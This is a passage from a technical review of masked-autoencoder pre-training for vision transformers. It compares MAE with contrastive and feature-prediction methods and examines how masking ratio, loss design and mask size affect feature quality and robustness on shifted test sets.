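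An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the mismatch harms MAE less than the TinyImageNet result implies. They had the network predict only the 96 highest-ranking PCA coefficients of each hidden patch instead of all 768 pixel values. Leaving out the low-ranking patterns lowered linear probing accuracy only from 73.5% to 72.3%, and fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 84.6%. Predicting the broad appearance of hidden patches is evidently enough for the network to learn most of what it learns, although these patterns lie within single patches and so aren't the same as patterns across whole images.

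### Texture and shape

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, a masked method that predicts raw pixels as MAE does. They trained linear classifiers on the features and tested them on ImageNet pictures with altered textures. Compared with a network trained on labels, the SimMIM classifier relied more on texture and the MoCo v3 classifier more on shape. Fine-grained noise also hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3. Fine-tuning narrowed both differences but did not remove them.

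This fits the complaint that pixel prediction rewards local detail, but the comparison uses only the method's usual masking ratio, so it cannot show whether another ratio would help. Kong and colleagues found that MAE's shape bias barely changed between 25% and 75% masking.

Contrastive training also has a weakness. In MoCo v3's later layers, every patch attends to nearly the same places, usually the outline of the main object. This helps the model tell whole images apart but makes the patches hard to distinguish from each other.

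Park and colleagues therefore trained a network on a weighted sum of the two losses, with 20% of the weight on the contrastive one:

| Pre-training | iNaturalist 2018, accuracy | ADE20K, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM alone | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| MoCo v3 alone | 66.2 | 39.7 |
| Both losses | 68.8 | 42.2 |

Pixel prediction does worse than contrastive learning here, even on ADE20K, which should suit it. But adding pixel prediction to contrastive learning improves both scores, so it must teach the network something contrastive learning does not.

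### Predicting features instead of pixels

If pixels are a bad target, one alternative is to hide part of the image and predict its features. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, introduced a method of this kind called I-JEPA. It uses three networks:

1. The context encoder processes the visible patches.
2. The target encoder processes the whole image and produces a list of features for each patch.
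3. The predictor takes the context encoder's output and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the target encoder's features there.

The program usually chooses four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image. With *B_i* for the patches in block *i*, *s_j* for the target features of patch *j* and *ŝ_j* for the prediction, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j\in B_i}\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j\rVert^2$$

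The target features are meant to leave out unpredictable detail. However, both encoders could learn to produce the same output for every image, which would make the loss zero and the features useless. To prevent this collapse, training sets the target encoder's weights to a slowly moving average of the context encoder's instead of adjusting them directly. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes such asymmetry as central to preventing collapse in this family of methods. MAE doesn't need this precaution because its targets are fixed.

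I-JEPA outperforms MAE in linear probing on most tasks that involve identifying what an image shows. Both networks below are ViT-Huge, but I-JEPA trained for 300 epochs and MAE for 1,600.

| Linear probing task | MAE | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 87.5 |
| Places205, types of scene | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018, species | 32.9 | 47.6 |
| Counting objects | 90.5 | 86.7 |
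| Judging distance | 72.4 | 72.4 |

MAE is better at counting, and the two are equal at judging distance. This roughly fits the idea that predicting features discards some spatial detail along with the noise.

The most direct test changed only the prediction target. With ViT-Large and labels for 1% of ImageNet, linear probing accuracy was 66.9% when I-JEPA predicted features and 40.7% when it predicted pixels, even though the pixel version trained for longer. This gap probably overstates the weakness of pixel prediction. MAE, which also predicts pixels, reached 67.1% with the same labels and network size, compared with 69.4% for I-JEPA, when each was evaluated with the better of linear probing and fine-tuning. The pixel version of I-JEPA also seems to have used masks designed for feature prediction.

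Replacing pixels with a more abstract target does not necessarily produce better features. In tests by He and colleagues, a ViT-Large trained with BEiT's codes as targets reached 52.1% in linear probing, compared with 75.8% for MAE. Switching MAE's own targets from pixels to the same kind of codes lowered its linear probing accuracy from 73.5% to 71.6%. The network that produces the codes was itself trained to compress and reconstruct images, so the codes may have much of the same weakness as pixels.

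I-JEPA predicts features rather than pixels, but it masks about as heavily as MAE. Its context encoder receives a quarter of the patches on average, although its target encoder receives all of them. A high masking ratio alone is not enough for feature prediction either, because the arrangement of the mask also matters a great deal. Hiding everything outside one quadrant still leaves a quarter of the image visible, but accuracy with 1% of the labels was then 15.5%, compared with 54.2% for the usual blocks.

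Later work has extended the approach to video and tabular data. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2.1, a video version from the same year, as one example.

### The linear-probing gap and partial fine-tuning

*An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) introduced MoCo v3, the method usually compared with MAE. In linear probing on ImageNet with ViT-Large, MoCo v3 reaches 77.6% accuracy, and MAE reaches 75.8% after 1,600 epochs of pretraining. The gap is much wider with the smaller ViT-Base, where MoCo v3 reaches 76.7% and MAE reaches 68.0%.

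Kaiming He and colleagues reply that a linear classifier is the wrong test. Suppose two features are both high or both low for cats, while for dogs one is high and the other low. Together the features identify the animal perfectly, but a linear classifier fails because no weighted sum of them separates cats from dogs. A small nonlinear layer could easily separate them.

Their evidence is the jump from 73.5% to 81.0% when they fine-tuned a single block. Training only the half of that block that processes each patch separately was enough for 79.1%. (The starting point is below 75.8% because this model trained for 800 passes.)

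Extra capacity can't explain why MAE overtook MoCo v3, because both models had the same labels and the same extra weights. A tuned block has about 12.6 million weights, compared with about one million in the linear classifier, so it could have learned the classes from the more than one million labels in either model. Yet MAE was ahead as soon as one block could change, and it led by 2.6 points with four blocks. The better explanation is that MAE's features contain more useful information, but in a form that is harder for a linear classifier to use.

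MAE also outperformed MoCo v3 after full fine-tuning on other tasks. With ViT-Large, MoCo v3 scored 49.3 on COCO boxes and 49.1 on ADE20K, at least four points below MAE on both. Linear probes can be very misleading. On the species task in the table above, MAE's ViT-Huge scored 32.9% with a linear classifier but 83.0% after fine-tuning.

The sceptics still have a point about convenience, because someone who wants to search a photo collection, or who has few labels and little computing power, needs features that work without further training. A strong but tangled representation is a disadvantage in those cases.

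Part of the problem is also which layer researchers take the features from. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested different layers of the released MAE ViT-Huge in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% at block 24 but only 55.0% at block 32, the last. They attribute the drop to MAE's decoder being too weak, so that the last encoder blocks take over some of the work of producing pixels.

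### How far the networks attend

The argument for heavy masking implies that a network should gather information from distant patches. Researchers check this with the mean attention distance, which is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by how much attention each receives. If *a_ij* is the attention that patch *i* gives to patch *j*, *p_i* is the position of patch *i* and there are *N* patches, then

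$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate attention patterns, and each head has its own value of *d*. Three groups have reached what look like conflicting results:

| Study | Masked models | Finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | SimMIM | Local and long-range heads in every layer, with a short average distance | Label-trained network and MoCo v3 |
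| Park and colleagues | SimMIM, BEiT and MAE | Shorter distances than in contrastive networks | MoCo v3, DINO and a SimCLR variant |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | MAE | 80 to 120 pixels in every head and layer | Published plot for a standard ViT |

Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) found in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* that label-trained networks and MoCo v3 attend locally in early layers and more globally in later ones. But in SimMIM, the average attention distance stayed about as short as in the early layers of the label-trained network and fell slightly with depth. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) found in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* that MAE has long-range attention from the first layer on, even with no patches hidden. They suggest that the 75% masking during training forces the encoder to attend to distant patches.

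Differences between SimMIM and MAE explain some of this. SimMIM passes mask tokens through the encoder, and its decoder is a single linear layer, so the encoder has to fill in the missing pixels, and nearby patches are the most useful for that. MAE fills them in with an eight-block decoder. SimMIM also hides squares of 32 by 32 pixels, twice the width of MAE's patches, and Xie and colleagues found that its attention distance varied with both the masking ratio and the size of the squares.

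That can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues also measured MAE and found shorter distances than in contrastive networks. The two results for MAE may still be compatible, since distances of 80 to 120 pixels could be long compared with the early layers of a standard ViT and short compared with the later layers of MoCo v3. Shrivastava and colleagues took their comparison from a plot in the original Vision Transformer paper instead of measuring a second network on the same images, so their result is hard to compare with the others.

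The meaning of an average attention distance of 80 to 120 pixels is also unclear. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the average would be about 117 for a head that attends equally to every patch, and about 86 for one in which every patch attends only to the centre. Neither head necessarily relates distant parts of an object, such as an ear and a paw. Shrivastava and colleagues found that images of different classes began to separate only around layers 9 and 10 of 12, although attention was already long-range in layer 1, so range alone cannot explain the separation.

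Long-range attention isn't clearly better either. Xie and colleagues compared SimMIM networks trained with different masks and found the best fine-tuned accuracy where attention was relatively local. When Park and colleagues restricted MoCo v3's attention to nearby patches, linear probing accuracy fell but fine-tuned accuracy rose. A more informative experiment would measure MAE encoders trained at several masking ratios, along with SimMIM and MoCo v3, on the same images.

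### Pixio against DINOv3

By 2025, the usual choice for ready-made image features was the DINO family, which learns by matching features across different crops of an image. Yang and colleagues challenged it with Pixio, an enlarged MAE that predicts only pixels. Pixio still masks 75% of each image, but in blocks of 4 by 4 patches. It also has a deeper decoder and eight class tokens (extra tokens that summarise the whole image). They trained a network with 5.4 billion weights on 2 billion web images, then trained smaller networks to copy its features.

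The table compares one of these, which has 631 million weights, to a DINOv3 network with 841 million and to the original MAE ViT-Huge. Higher scores are better except for depth and 3D points, where the scores are errors.

| Task | MAE | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor depth (NYUv2), larger head | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Indoor depth (NYUv2), linear head | 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.366 |
| Depth in driving scenes (KITTI), linear head | 4.419 | 4.944 | 3.494 |
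| KITTI depth without training on KITTI | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Depth in an animated film (Sintel), without training on it | 0.650 | 0.393 | 0.535 |
| 3D points from two views (ScanNet++) | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| ADE20K, larger head | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| ADE20K, linear head | 35.2 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Satellite images (LoveDA), larger head | 50.2 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Robot learning (CortexBench) | not reported | 75.3 | 78.4 |

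The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from depth estimation with a linear layer on frozen features, a test on which they expect pixel prediction to fail. Pixio's error is about a third lower than DINOv3's indoors, and even the original MAE beats DINOv3 on driving scenes. Pixel prediction seems to make geometry easy to extract and object classes harder.

ImageNet classification fits that pattern. DINOv3 beats Pixio in linear probing, though fine-tuning one block narrows the gap substantially. Some of DINOv3's lead may come from its data, since repeated ImageNet photographs make up 10% of its training set. Data makes a large difference on this test, where networks with Pixio's design reached 77.2% nearest-neighbour accuracy after pre-training on ImageNet and 59.5% after the same amount of training on the web images.

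Pixio and DINOv3 also differ in data and design, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training target. But they do show that pixel prediction can produce competitive features. They also suggest that the masking ratio was not what limited MAE. When Yang and colleagues trained the original MAE design on the same 2 billion images, it scored 37.2 on ADE20K, against 46.8 for a version with their changes to the masks, decoder and class tokens.

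A failed experiment with Pixio supports Balestriero and LeCun's argument. Computing the loss on visible patches as well as hidden ones made Pixio substantially worse on later tasks, so plain reconstruction seems to be a poor way to learn features, even in a large modern network.

DINOv3's success is weak evidence about how much to mask. Yang and colleagues list its predecessor, DINOv2, among the methods that mask large areas, but both models also learn by comparing several views of each image, eight in DINOv3's case. I-JEPA is better evidence that feature prediction can work with heavy masking, because it doesn't compare views.

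Yang and colleagues are themselves uneasy about masking still images, partly because the network never processes a complete picture during pre-training. They plan to move to video, where a network can predict future frames from earlier ones without artificial gaps.

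## Whether heavier masking makes features more robust

If the argument for heavy masking is right, a network that has learned to recognise a dog from a few scattered patches should also be better at recognising one that is drawn, blurred or partly hidden behind a fence. The evidence for this is mixed. Masking 75% of the image gives better accuracy on unusual images than masking less does, but it also gives better accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the gain on unusual images is not clearly larger than that improvement would predict. Masking 90% makes the features noticeably worse for recognising drawings.

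### Five masking ratios and five shifted test sets

Kong and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the ViT-Base encoders from their comparison of five masking ratios. They had trained each encoder for 800 passes through ImageNet and kept every other setting from the original MAE. They tested linear classifiers trained on ordinary photographs on five sets of shifted images, without further training. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, each network's shape bias, and its score for outlining objects on COCO after fine-tuning.

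| Masking ratio | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Shape bias | COCO outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 34.7 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 28.2 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 40.3 | 11.5 | 18.7 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 46.7 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 32.1 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 54.2 | 18.2 | 25.2 | 15.5 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 36.4 |
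| 90% | 63.0 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 34.4 |

The encoder trained with 75% masking did best in every column, which makes it the best choice of the five for classifying sketches. The comparison may favour it slightly, because He and colleagues had chosen the other training settings for 75% masking, but its lead over lighter masking is large on most of the tests.

This does not yet show that heavy masking makes a network robust, because the 75% encoder is also the best on ordinary photographs, and networks that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted ones too. A larger network or a longer training run might have raised all these scores similarly.

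### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Researchers try to separate the two with a quantity called effective robustness. They test many networks on both ordinary and shifted images, then fit a curve *β* that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a network *f* is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

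If networks with 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically classify 40% of sketches correctly, a network that scores 70% and 45% has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points. A network that improves on both tests still has an effective robustness of zero if its sketch accuracy is typical for its photograph accuracy.

Fitting a reliable curve requires many networks trained in different ways, and Kong and colleagues' sweep has only five. But the 90% network's ordinary accuracy falls between those of the 50% and 75% networks, so a straight line between those two gives a reasonable estimate of how the 90% network should do on each shifted set.

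| Test set | 50% masked | 90% masked, expected | 90% masked, measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 49.5 | −0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 13.9 | 15.6 | 15.9 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.4 | 23.5 | 19.1 | −4.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.6 | 13.7 | 10.5 | −3.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | −0.5 |

On new photographs, the 90% network does almost exactly as well as its ImageNet accuracy predicts. On renditions and sketches, it does much worse than predicted, and worse even than the 50% network, which it beats by 2.9 points on ImageNet. Masking 90% therefore seems to weaken the network in a way that tests on ordinary photographs don't detect.

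The shortfall is about 1,300 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R and about 1,600 of the 50,000 in ImageNet-Sketch, far more than chance in the choice of test images would produce. On ImageNet-A it is about 35 of the 7,500 images, which could be noise.

A more serious problem is that Kong and colleagues report one result for each ratio, without error bars, so we don't know how much a second training run would differ. They also trained another network at 75% masking, keeping the 16-pixel masks but having the Vision Transformer divide the image into 8-pixel patches. It scored 1.6 points higher than the first 75% network on ImageNet and 3.3 points higher on sketches, but 4.5 points lower on ObjectNet. Scores on individual shifted datasets can evidently move by several points for reasons other than the masking ratio. The 90% network's weakness is more believable because it appears on both renditions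 and sketches, although the two sets overlap in content.

### Whether robustness improves up to 75%

Below 75% masking, the evidence for any effective robustness is inconsistent. Every network's accuracy on ImageNet-v2 is between 12.7 and 13.5 points lower than its ordinary accuracy. Heavier masking raised both accuracies but didn't make the network any less sensitive to this mild shift.

As the masking ratio rose, each point of accuracy gained on ordinary photographs came with a smaller gain on the renditions in ImageNet-R. That gain was 0.66 points between 10% and 25% masking, 0.58 between 25% and 50%, and 0.38 between 50% and 75%. The last increase is the one that distinguishes MAE from most of its predecessors.

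On ObjectNet, the gains increase over the same three steps, from 0.35 to 0.37 to 0.59 extra points. Part of this increase comes from the scale, because a point of accuracy is harder to gain near 0% than near 50%. Researchers often correct for this by plotting the log-odds of accuracy *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, the ObjectNet trend is close to a straight line, but the gains on renditions still slow down.

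It is tempting to skip the curve and simply divide shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy:

| Masking ratio | Share of accuracy kept on ImageNet-v2 | Share kept on ImageNet-R | Share kept on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 31% | 15% |
| 25% | 75% | 35% | 19% |
| 50% | 78% | 37% | 21% |
| 75% | 80% | 37% | 23% |
| 90% | 79% | 30% | 17% |

These shares are only a rough guide to robustness. On ImageNet-v2, the loss stays at about 13 points as masking increases from 10% to 75%, but the share rises from 73% to 80% because the same loss is subtracted from a higher ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a proper comparison would use ordinary accuracy on those 200, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

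For the network trained at 90% masking, the shares of accuracy kept and the straight-line estimate agree. This network keeps about as little of its accuracy on renditions and sketches as the one trained at 10%. That is probably the best support for Kong and colleagues' claim that very heavy masking resembles very light masking. Results on ordinary accuracy and object detection mostly contradict the claim.

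### Why drawings might be harder after 90% masking

ImageNet-v2 and ObjectNet contain photographs, which preserve textures such as a dog's fur. A tattoo or pencil sketch of a dog keeps the outline but loses the texture of the fur. A network that relies heavily on texture would therefore do well on new photographs and badly on drawings, as the network trained with 90% masking does.

The network trained at 90% masking also scores lower on shape bias, at 0.20 compared with about 0.25 for the networks trained at 25% to 75%. The test uses 1,280 artificial images, made by combining 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures, so that the outline suggests one class and the surface another. Kong and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of images classified correctly by their shape. A weak network could score low because it recognises few images of any kind, which may partly explain the 0.14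 at 10% masking. This cannot explain why the 90% network scores below the 50% network, because the 90% network is more accurate on ordinary photographs.

One possible cause is that about 20 scattered patches rarely show a connected stretch of outline, while a single patch can show fur, feathers or grass. Texture would then be the most reliable clue during training. Kong and colleagues also published attention maps in which the network trained with 90% masking attends to more of the background and misses parts of a dog, a cat and a bee. These few examples illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it.

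The COCO results suggest, however, that the 90% network still has useful information about shape. After fine-tuning, it traced objects better than the 50% network, scoring 34.4 against 32.1. This does not contradict the results on drawings, because COCO consists of photographs and fine-tuning can change which features the network relies on. Fine-tuning on ImageNet might therefore remove the weakness on drawings, but the sweep did not test this, since all its classification results come from frozen encoders.

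### MAE compared with training on labels

People usually fine-tune MAE before using it. In 2021, He and colleagues compared the robustness of their fine-tuned networks with that of same-sized networks trained from scratch on ImageNet labels. Neither group was trained specifically for the shifted images. The ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error, so lower is better, while the other columns give accuracy.

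| Network | Training | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Labels only | 45.8 | 27.2 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| ViT-Base | MAE | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| ViT-Large | Labels only | 42.3 | 29.6 | 50.9 | 37.5 |
| ViT-Large | MAE | 41.8 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 45.3 |
| ViT-Huge | Labels only | 41.3 | 33.1 | 50.3 | 38.0 |
| ViT-Huge | MAE | 33.8 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 49.6 |
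| ViT-Huge, 448-pixel images | MAE | 36.8 | 76.7 | 66.5 | 50.9 |
| Best earlier published results | Various | 42.5 | 35.8 | 48.7 | 36.0 |

Kaiming He and colleagues emphasise the largest networks, where MAE has a large advantage. ViT-Huge classifies 68.2% of ImageNet-A images correctly after MAE pre-training, compared with 33.1% after training on labels alone. The MAE-pre-trained model also scores 14 points higher on renditions and almost 12 points higher on sketches.

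With ViT-Base, however, MAE does worse than label training on three of the four tests. Its mean corruption error is 5.9 points higher, and it is about a point behind on both renditions and sketches. Yet it is more accurate on ordinary photographs. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022) lists the MAE network at 83.6%, compared with 82.3% for He and colleagues' label-trained network. MAE's effective robustness relative to the label-trained network is therefore negative on those three tests.

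All the MAE networks in the table were trained with 75% of each image hidden. With this ratio, robustness was lower in a small network and much higher in a large one, so heavy masking alone is clearly not enough. He and colleagues did not vary the ratio in this experiment, so a ViT-Huge pre-trained at 50% might have done just as well.

MAE networks gain much more from size than label-trained ones do. From ViT-Base to ViT-Huge, the accuracy of the label-trained networks rises only from 82.3% to 83.1% on ordinary photographs and from 49.4% to 50.3% on renditions. He et al. found that their large label-trained networks tended to overfit the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, so part of MAE's lead at that size comes from a weak baseline. Another pre-training method that lets a large network use its capacity might produce a similar lead, but the table includes no such method at matching sizes.

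For ViT-Huge, the gain on corrupted images may also come mostly from better ordinary accuracy. An 800-pass version of the MAE network reached 85.8% on ImageNet, with 16% fewer errors than the label-trained network. The 1,600-pass version in the table has 18% lower corruption error than the label-trained network. The gains on renditions and ImageNet-A are much too large to explain this way.

### Other ways of damaging the image

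Masking is only one way to damage an image before asking a network to restore it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, compared it with four others:

- **Super-resolution** shrinks the image, by a factor of 8 in the best setting, and enlarges it again. The network restores the lost detail.
- **Deblurring** starts from a blurred image.
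- **Denoising** starts from an image with random noise added to every pixel.
- **Masked frequency modelling** uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the image as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry broad areas of colour, and fast waves carry edges and fine detail. The program removes either the slow or the fast waves, at random, and the network predicts the missing ones.

The researchers pre-trained ViT-Base for 300 passes on each task, fine-tuned it on ImageNet labels and ran six robustness tests. Two of the tests, FGSM and PGD, are adversarial attacks, which use the network's own gradients to find small pixel changes that cause mistakes. FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and PGD takes several such steps. The label-trained network uses another group's training recipe.

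| Pre-training | ImageNet | FGSM | PGD | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | 81.8 | 46.3 | 21.2 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| MAE | 82.9 | 38.9 | 11.2 | 52.3 | 31.5 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4 | 46.1 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Deblurring | 81.7 | 42.5 | 17.2 | 49.2 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 33.2 |
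| Denoising | 82.7 | 47.6 | 24.3 | 47.8 | 30.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Masked frequencies | 83.1 | 47.7 | 24.4 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 48.6 | 34.8 |

MAE has the worst scores in the table on both attacks and on corrupted images. Its accuracy under PGD is about half that of the network with no pre-training. But on the three natural shifts, it beats the label-trained network by 2 to 4 points.

The comparison with denoising is especially useful because the two networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, at 82.9% and 82.7%, so accuracy on those photographs cannot explain why the denoising network does much better against attacks and corruption. The two are practically tied on renditions, and MAE is slightly ahead on ImageNet-A.

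Xie, Li and colleagues conclude that these other tasks generally give more robust networks than masking patches. Super-resolution, denoising and masking frequencies each beat MAE on at least five of the six tests, but deblurring does worse than MAE on ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches. Deblurring also has the lowest ordinary accuracy, so its features may just be weaker overall.

The comparison is not entirely fair to MAE, because 300 passes is a short run for it and its encoder receives only a quarter of the patches in each pass, while the encoders for the other tasks receive the whole image. But longer training does not seem to solve the corruption problem. He and colleagues trained a ViT-Base for 1,600 passes, and its corruption error was still 51.7, hardly better than the 52.3 here. Accuracy on renditions was 48.3% in both cases. Only accuracy on ImageNet-A improved much, from 31.5%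 to 35.9%.

How robust MAE looks at this size also depends on which of the two label-trained networks it is compared with. Their ordinary accuracy differs by only half a point, but one scores 44.7% on renditions and the other 49.4%. MAE, at 48.3%, looks clearly more robust than the first and slightly less robust than the second. Claims about small networks therefore warrant caution unless they still hold when the training recipe changes.

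Masking patches gave ResNet-50, a convolutional network, no advantage. Compared with training on labels alone, SimMIM pre-training did equally well on corrupted images and worse on the other five tests and on ordinary ImageNet. Masked frequency modelling did better than labels alone on corrupted images and on all three natural shifts, but not against the attacks.

The frequency experiments also give reason to doubt that the share of hidden values matters much in itself. With the default cut-off, low frequencies make up about 1.6% of the spectrum of a 224-pixel image. Fine-tuned accuracy was 82.3% when the network always predicted that 1.6% and 82.4% when it always predicted the other 98.4%, compared with 76.5% when it reconstructed undamaged images. The few low frequencies contain much of an image's information, so the choice of what to hide matters more than the amount hidden.

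Heavy damage helped somewhat within each task. The best settings for super-resolution and denoising were much more severe than those engineers use to restore images. But ordinary accuracy varied by at most 0.3 points across the settings for either task. The robustness tests used one network per task, so they cannot show whether more severe damage makes a network more robust.

### More robustness at the same ratio

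A change to the loss can improve robustness substantially while the masking ratio stays at 75%. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to the hidden patches that the network reconstructs badly. If *l_k* is the squared error on patch *k*, the new loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, l_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = l_k^{\,1.5}$$

Training treats the patch weights as constants, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing them. A patch with four times the error of another gets eight times the weight. Smooth sky therefore counts for very little, and training concentrates on patches that simple blending cannot fill in.

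They pre-trained ViT-Base with each version of the loss and trained linear classifiers on the frozen features. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose from 55.4% to 58.6%, while average accuracy over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 15.0% to 22.2%.

| Test | Standard MAE loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Brightness | 28.5 | 46.4 |
| Frost | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Contrast | 9.8 | 20.4 |
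| Defocus blur | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| Impulse noise | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Pixelation | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The average gain on corrupted images is more than twice the gain on ordinary ones. Among the corruptions, the gain is largest for changes in brightness, contrast and weather, and smallest for pixelation and noise. If a change in the loss can produce these gains at a fixed masking ratio, a difference in robustness between two masked autoencoders is weak evidence about the effect of their masking ratios unless everything else is the same.

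These networks had low accuracy to begin with, so the improvement may not carry over to more accurate ones. Fine-tuning may also remove it. In the same paper, an extra loss term that pushes the features of different images apart raised linear probing accuracy with ViT-Base from 55.4% to 58.5%, but raised accuracy after fine-tuning only from 82.9% to 83.0%. That term also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A and on every type of corruption, again with a frozen encoder.

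### Blurred images and missing patches

Shrivastava and colleagues describe MAE as highly robust to blur and occlusion. They tested a fine-tuned ViT-Base on 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. The classes included several dog breeds as well as easily distinguished things such as balloons, mosques and speedboats.

Accuracy was 89.8% under the mildest blur and 80.8% under the strongest. Each of the ten blur levels replaces a pixel with a weighted average over a small square, either 5, 7 or 11 pixels wide. Once the weights within a square are nearly equal, a higher blur setting changes little, which is why accuracy stays between 87.4% and 88.0% over three of the levels. All the squares are narrower than a 16-pixel patch, so the general appearance of each patch survives.

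To test occlusion, the researchers estimated how much attention the network gives each patch, then hid the patches that received the most. Accuracy stayed high until half the patches were missing and dropped sharply after 60%. With 90% hidden, the network still classified 60.8% of the images correctly, which is impressive given that only the 20 or so patches with the least attention were visible. But attention is an imperfect guide to importance, and without a comparison to randomly hidden patches, it is hard to know how severe this test is.

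The features also changed fairly little. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and the damaged image, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. It was 0.79 under the strongest blur and 0.67 with 90% of the patches hidden. Under the strongest blur, most images kept nearly the same features, but the features of a minority changed drastically. The similarity averaged about 0.92 for images that the network still classified correctly and 0.29 for those it got wrong.

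In a related check, they drew 100 random masks for the same image and found that the encoder's features pointed in nearly the same direction every time. This is the clearest sign of how masking could make features robust to occlusion. During pre-training, the encoder receives a different quarter of the image each time, so features that depend on one patch are of limited use.

None of this shows that heavy masking caused the robustness. Shrivastava and colleagues tested only a network trained with 75% masking and did not compare it with networks trained at other ratios or with labels. They also used only 500 images. At 80% accuracy, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, and choosing a different ten classes could change the accuracy much more.

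The missing comparison affects how to interpret their results on ImageNet-C. They report accuracy above 75% for many of the corruptions, including all the weather effects, and describe this as strong robustness. But in He and colleagues' experiments, an MAE network of this size made more errors on ImageNet-C than a label-trained one, so high accuracy on ten classes could still be lower than a label-trained network's. Accuracy also fell more steeply under noise than under the other corruptions, and Shrivastava and colleagues say that MAE struggles on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

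Assran, Caron and colleagues trained a network directly for this kind of robustness. Their method hides patches in one view of an image and trains the encoder to produce features similar to those of another, complete view. To see what the features retained, they hid 70% of the patches in some test images and used a separate generative model to turn the features back into pictures. Background, pose and lighting varied between the generated pictures, but the main object stayed the same.

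This visual demonstration on selected examples shows that an encoder can represent an object from under a third of its patches when the loss explicitly rewards that. MAE's loss never compares the features of a masked image with those of the complete one, so any stability under masking has to arise indirectly from predicting pixels.

Kong and colleagues have released trained encoders from their experiments, so researchers could run a better test of the masking ratio without repeating the pre-training. They could blur images or hide patches and compare encoders trained at different ratios. If training with missing patches produces robustness to occlusion, the 90% encoder should lose accuracy most slowly as more patches are hidden, even though it is worse than the 50% encoder at recognising sketches.

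## How much of the gain comes from the size and placement of the masks

He and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both varied the masking ratio by hiding individually chosen squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With masks that small, hiding more of the image also puts the hidden pixels further from the visible ones, so an apparent effect of the ratio could be an effect of distance. Experiments that vary mask size separately mostly support this. Large masks can work well at low ratios, and with the ratio fixed at 75%, larger masks have raised accuracy by as much as 19 points. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because two masks with the same average distance can give very different results.

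### Measuring the distance

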